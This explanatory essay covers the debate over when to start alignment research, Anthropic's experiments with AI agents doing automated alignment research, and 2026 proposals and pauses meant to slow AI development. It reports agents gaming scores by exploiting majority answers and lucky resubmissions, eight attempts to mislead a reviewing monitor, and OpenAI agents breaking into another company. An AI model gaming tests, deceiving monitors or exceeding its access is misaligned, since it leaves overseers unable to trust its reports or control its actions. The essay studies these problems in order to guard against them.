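Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, gave the best-known version of the objection that this work was premature. He said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. People have not yet reached Mars, so they have little reason to worry about crowding there and little idea what to do about it.

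The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that companies were spending huge sums on making AI more capable, while nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars. He thought a better comparison was a plan to send people to Mars without working out what they would breathe when they arrived. He added that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would say it was too soon to start work.

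The asteroid is a weaker comparison than the missing air. Astronomers could calculate an asteroid's path and size, and engineers would know roughly what they had to move. In 2015 nobody knew when advanced AI would arrive or what form it would take.

Ng's remark implies both that the problem was far off and that nobody could do much about it yet. The first claim now looks wrong, since within eleven years OpenAI had to stop its own agents after they broke into another company. The second was more reasonable, because a researcher in 2015 who wanted to know how a general-purpose language model behaves when told to lie had no such model to study.

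Starting too early was also cheap. The Institute's entire budget for 2009 was about $540,000, according to Karnofsky. Wasting all of it would have been a tiny loss compared with the harm from finding out, once the danger was obvious, that a necessary piece of research takes ten years. This argument supports only a small early field, because thousands of researchers could have wasted far more on the wrong kind of machine.

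### Handing the work to AI

People can now study the systems they want to make safe, so early work suffers less from nearsightedness than it did in 2012. But if AI will soon do research better and more cheaply than people, perhaps people should wait and leave alignment, making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, to the AI systems themselves. This new reason to wait turns Karnofsky's argument that better tools might make earlier theory useless into a practical plan.

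Anthropic has tested parts of this plan. In the experiment described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Claude agents did far better than two human researchers at using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. But when tried with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production systems, one of the agents' best methods improved the score by half a point, which was no more than random variation. The agents also looked for shortcuts. In the mathematics test, for example, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could score well without learning anything from the weak supervisor.

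In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public tests can measure, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, obedience to disguised harmful requests, invented claims and the pursuit of unnecessary power. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to retrain a small open model, trained it for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again.

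The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean across three to five tests, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is only 40%. If it achieves nothing on one test, the combined score is zero. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

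The agents improved the scores for all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, so the agents are unlikely to have merely learned to pass particular tests.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience of AI safety spent up to eight hours each and proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents also cost less, at $960 in model fees for five agents working 48 hours (about $4 an hour each), compared with $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours.

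The contest was uneven, however, because the researchers never saw how well their ideas worked and could not revise them. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, but one badly chosen setting could make a good idea fail this way. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it also benefited from luck. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human ideas 20%. But this compares the agents' best methods with the average human idea, and the best human proposal came much closer to the agents' result. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

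They also gave 30 runs a researcher's idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. But assigning the agents different directions had helped a lot in the earlier experiment, so how much guidance agents need may depend on the problem.

Another test came closest to the plan for an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI would align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Using about 2,400 training examples, it raised the early version's score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on the same kind of simulated conversation that the researchers used to compare the two versions. Anthropic's full training also has to deal with problems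 outside these ten.

### Who checks the answer

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, presents the same study on Anthropic's blog but leaves "well-characterized" out of the title. The omitted word is an important limit on the result, because the agents could make progress only where somebody had already identified the failure and built a way to measure it. They had no such starting point for failures that were new or too rare to appear in tests. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive later training on other tasks, or whether the methods damaged abilities they had not measured. They also expect some dangerous behaviour to appear only when agents work for days at a time. Testing for this would be slow, so alignment research could fall behind capability research, where results come faster.

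The researchers found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. But the monitor relied largely on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, which a more deceptive system might not do.

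Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could lead to disaster even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. In the plan they examine, people and AI agents together estimate how likely the next generation of AI is to have hidden aims. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys that generation, which then helps to assess its successor.

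Researchers can't measure the danger directly by giving an AI the chance to do serious harm. They have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, judge how much these reveal, and combine the results. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three tests misses a dangerous system 10% of the time. If the tests fail independently, all three will miss it only once in 1,000 times. If they share a flaw that makes them fail together, all three will miss it once in ten times. An agent that wrongly treated the tests as independent could report every result correctly and still understate the chance of missing a dangerous system by a factor of 100.

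People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice but leaves the ones they miss. Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots. An agent may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test", which could reveal the test to the model being tested.

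Scientists usually correct their errors when later experiments fail. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't depend on this, because the first sign of an error might be the release of a dangerous system. Their paper doesn't show how often such errors would occur, and careful developers could release systems gradually and learn from small failures. But the paper identifies work that can't wait for better machines, because people need it to decide whether to trust those machines.

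One of the two most promising approaches is to train agents on research that people can check, then test whether their good judgement carries over to research that people can't. The other is to break hard judgements into parts small enough to check. Neither is reliable yet. Current agents can run many of the necessary experiments and can practise on questions whose answers people already know. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour: people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods that pass them, and people refine the results. People also have to keep working on the tests, because tests stop being informative as models improve.

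## Proposals to slow, watch and steer the process

An intelligence explosion would leave people little time to build tests and judge the results. In 2026, AI companies and their staff began to call for "pacing", which means holding AI development to a speed that safety work can match. Chan and colleagues list measures that they want governments to prepare in advance and activate as evidence emerges.

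### Reports and resident auditors

Governments could use compulsory reporting to track how strong the feedback loop had become, through indicators such as the share of research that AI does, though reporting would not slow the loop. Chan and colleagues also want companies to report how they decide to widen their internal use of AI, and any incidents it causes. They find that existing reporting rules either cover internal research poorly or do not specify which indicators a company must report. This gap is serious because a company uses its best systems for its own research before anyone outside sees them.

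Even accurate reports can arrive too late. If AI progress were ten times faster than it is today, a quarterly report would cover as much progress as now takes two and a half years.

Auditors who work inside a company could notice a change much sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Chan and colleagues compare such auditors to staff of the American agencies that supervise nuclear plants and banks.

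Auditors would act on the loop when a company decides to train a system or use it for research. But an auditor who can only observe has to rely on someone else to stop a dangerous project. Auditors may also become too friendly with the company, or fall behind if machines produce research faster than people can read it.

### A speed limit on the loop

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Amodei proposed a specific version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He accepts AI as a research aid but wants to prevent it from building its successor without human involvement. As Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains, a company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. A qualified agency could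 extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait.

The wait would set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, the interval between one round of improvement and the next. Its effect can be estimated from Chan and colleagues' worked example, in which each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the last. The estimate assumes that every doubling requires one new model and that research stops during each wait.

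| Wait after each new model | Time for nine doublings | Fastest pace the wait allows, compared with today's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | No limit |
| 14 days | 21 months | 9.8 times |
| 60 days | 33 months | 2.3 times |
| 90 days | 41 months | 1.5 times |

Nine doublings would take 40 months at today's pace, so a 90-day wait would cancel the whole gain over that range. A 14-day wait would have little effect at first and would still let progress become almost ten times as fast. Anthropic's version therefore serves more to test the procedure than to slow progress.

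In practice, waits would slow progress less than the table suggests, because people and older models would keep working. A company could also wait less often by making each model a bigger advance, or avoid the rule by dividing an advance into steps too small to trigger it. The exemption for safety research is another difficulty, because work such as training on human judgements began as safety research but also made language models commercially useful.

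### Conditions for going further

Another approach is to let a company continue a training run or deploy a new model only if it can show that its safeguards are good enough. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal by Alaga and Schuett, would have a developer pause some of its research whenever a model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. The developer would notify the others, and they would pause too.

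Amodei's November proposal would make such conditions law. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. This goes further than the framework Anthropic published in June, which according to Quartz (2026) would have let the government block or delay deployment. Blocking only a model's release would not stop the loop, because the company could still use the model for research.

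Amodei gave no values for the thresholds. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day, also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models, which has become harder as the models have improved.

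A shared threshold requires a common measure, and in November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that assigns every correct token a probability of one in four has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

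Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits and cross each one only after reaching a set standard in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

This loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the stage in which it learns to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit and still train much better research agents. The loss also differs little between models. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. (These must be some form of loss, since perplexity cannot fall below 1.) If nearly four years of progress changed the score by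 about 0.2, regulators would have to set limits in hundredths and make sure every company tested its models on the same text.

Enforcing these conditions also requires a way to stop work that breaks them. Chan and colleagues suggest closer oversight of data centres and an option to pause particular research workloads. They would also require some automated research to run on isolated networks, so that a system could not copy itself elsewhere or act on the outside world.

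### Agreements that rivals can check

An international agreement could apply any of these limits in several countries at once. Its main purpose would be to remove the fear that whoever slows down will lose, so each side would need a way to check that the others had slowed down too. Chan and colleagues want governments to pay for research on verification now, before they need an agreement.

Compliance would be hardest to check in a software-driven explosion. Large data centres are difficult to hide, so inspectors could probably count chips. But a software-driven explosion would not require new chips, so inspectors would have to find out what the existing ones were doing without learning commercial or military secrets. A fixed cap on compute would also become less effective over time. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the same compute achieves about six times as much after a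 year.

Chan and colleagues also propose smaller steps that do not depend on such inspections. Countries could share incident reports, agree on which early warning signs to report, and make clear how they would respond if another country began rapidly scaling up automated research. These steps would reduce the risk of war through misunderstanding but would not slow the loop.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

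In late July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories later passed 1,200. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

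The US government had already delayed some models by other means. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. These delays affected who could use the models but did not limit the companies' research.

OpenAI then paused some of its training after security incidents involving its agents. In its September post *Path to Astra*, the company said it had paused part of its latest models' reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September, after further incidents, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that training and evaluation would resume only when OpenAI itself was confident that it had additional safeguards.

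Amodei's first essay appeared on 12 September, between the two pauses. He asked for embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Anthropic has so far kept its commitment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company agreed in October to an assessment by METR, and Amodei wrote in November that embedded evaluators had begun work. That month METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

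On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A few days earlier the United States and China had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue about advanced AI. The channel is one of the smaller steps on Chan and colleagues' list. Neither the accord nor the announcement limits the pace of AI development.

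On 30 November Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. He said that no incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if security and alignment had not improved enough by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the lost time.

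By early December, none of this had led to a federal law limiting the pace of AI research. Amodei called his five principles an early outline of possible legislation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 but, like California's 2025 law, mainly concerns transparency.

The pauses of 2026 show that a leading company can stop a major training run for several weeks and survive. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described an industry consensus that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI did slow down alone, at what it called a "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards.

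These cases are much weaker evidence that the whole industry could slow down for long enough to matter. OpenAI stopped after incidents, when continuing would also have been risky for the company. Anthropic's delay is the better example because the company says it was precautionary, but it lasted six weeks, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes pacing could provide. Not every company joined in. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

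A company can also withdraw a voluntary commitment. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic's revised policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to doing alone. Amodei describes the November measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

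### Would rivals gain ground?

In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone is better off if all cooperate, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. AI companies are in this position if each would accept a general slowdown but gains by racing ahead when others slow down. Amodei called his company's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He wants a law partly because one careless company could endanger everyone. OpenAI argues similarly for shared standards, which would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

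An American law would not bind China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Following closely lets them use methods that American companies have already proved, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If American companies held new models back for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from those models.

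Direct limits on American research would shrink America's lead more, although ChinaTalk doubts that they would eliminate it. Capability rises slowly with compute. If each further step in capability takes ten times as much compute, a company that gives up half of its compute loses only about 0.3 of a step.

The estimate depends on how much Chinese companies gain by following, which is hard to measure from outside. It is also less reassuring the longer a slowdown lasts. A delay of a few months looks tolerable, but a two-year halt would probably require China's agreement or much tighter controls on chips. Amodei wants tighter controls, which may make an agreement harder to reach.

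### Chips that pile up during a pause

A pause might also make later progress more sudden. If a government banned large training runs for a year but let companies keep building data centres, the first run after the ban could use about 3.3 times as much compute as the last one before it, assuming chip supply grew at the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite. Researchers might also have collected a year's worth of ideas from small experiments. People would then face one large jump instead of several smaller ones, with no intermediate systems to learn from.

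This is a good argument against a complete halt with a fixed end date. It applies less to a limit on growth per period, which would still hold after the pause and could make companies use the extra chips gradually. Amodei's waiting period does not stop companies from training new models. The pauses of 2026 were too short to test the argument, since at that rate the chip supply grows by only about 15% in six weeks.

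### Who would hold the brake

Anyone with the power to stop dangerous research could also use it to stop a competitor's. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule might let a government slow every company except its favourite. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had a plan for aligning AI but not the officials in charge of the kill switch. He also argued that rules designed for companies with large legal teams would let established companies write them and keep newcomers out.

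The proposals partly answer his second complaint. Anthropic's June framework would apply only to companies that trained a model with more than 10^25 calculations and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. A small start-up would be exempt, but it would have to follow the rules once it grew large enough to threaten the leaders. Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, could more easily afford to comply.

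The danger of favouritism is harder to remove. A rule with precise triggers gives officials less room for it but is easier for companies to evade. Letting officials use their own judgement helps them respond to risks that nobody foresaw, but they can abuse that freedom. Amodei would give part of the testing to licensed outside organisations and let states pass stricter laws than the federal one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that states should have this power and that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause even when they have followed the rules.

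The American president, Donald Trump, currently opposes slowing AI development. In late September, CBS News reported him saying that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on the day he signed the accord he vowed never to "stifle" AI. His government's earlier restrictions on particular models suggest that he objects more to a general slowdown than to intervention. Even so, a federal limit on the pace of AI development is unlikely to become law soon without his support.

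### The cost of waiting

Delay would also postpone benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, each year of delay would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented.

Whether a delay is worth that loss depends on how much danger it removes. Suppose, as an invented example, that slowing AI by a year would lead to 40 million additional deaths, or about 0.5% of the world's population. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than half a percentage point. Someone who thinks the chance is tiny, or that another year would not reduce it, should oppose the delay. Governments could reduce the loss by limiting automated AI research but not medical uses of AI, although medical advances that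 depend on better models would still be delayed.

Some critics think pacing is far too weak. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate" even if other companies copy it. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A ban would avoid having to decide how fast is safe. But it would need a definition of the banned AI and the same means of verification, and other countries would have more reason to break it than to break a short delay.

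Amodei rejects a complete stop as neither feasible nor desirable. He also thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can now study models that deceive and cheat, so he expects extra time to be more useful. Anthropic says that during its own delay it moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Those repairs should make its models harder to steal or misuse, but they are not evidence that the next model will have the aims its makers intend, which is much harder to establish in six weeks.
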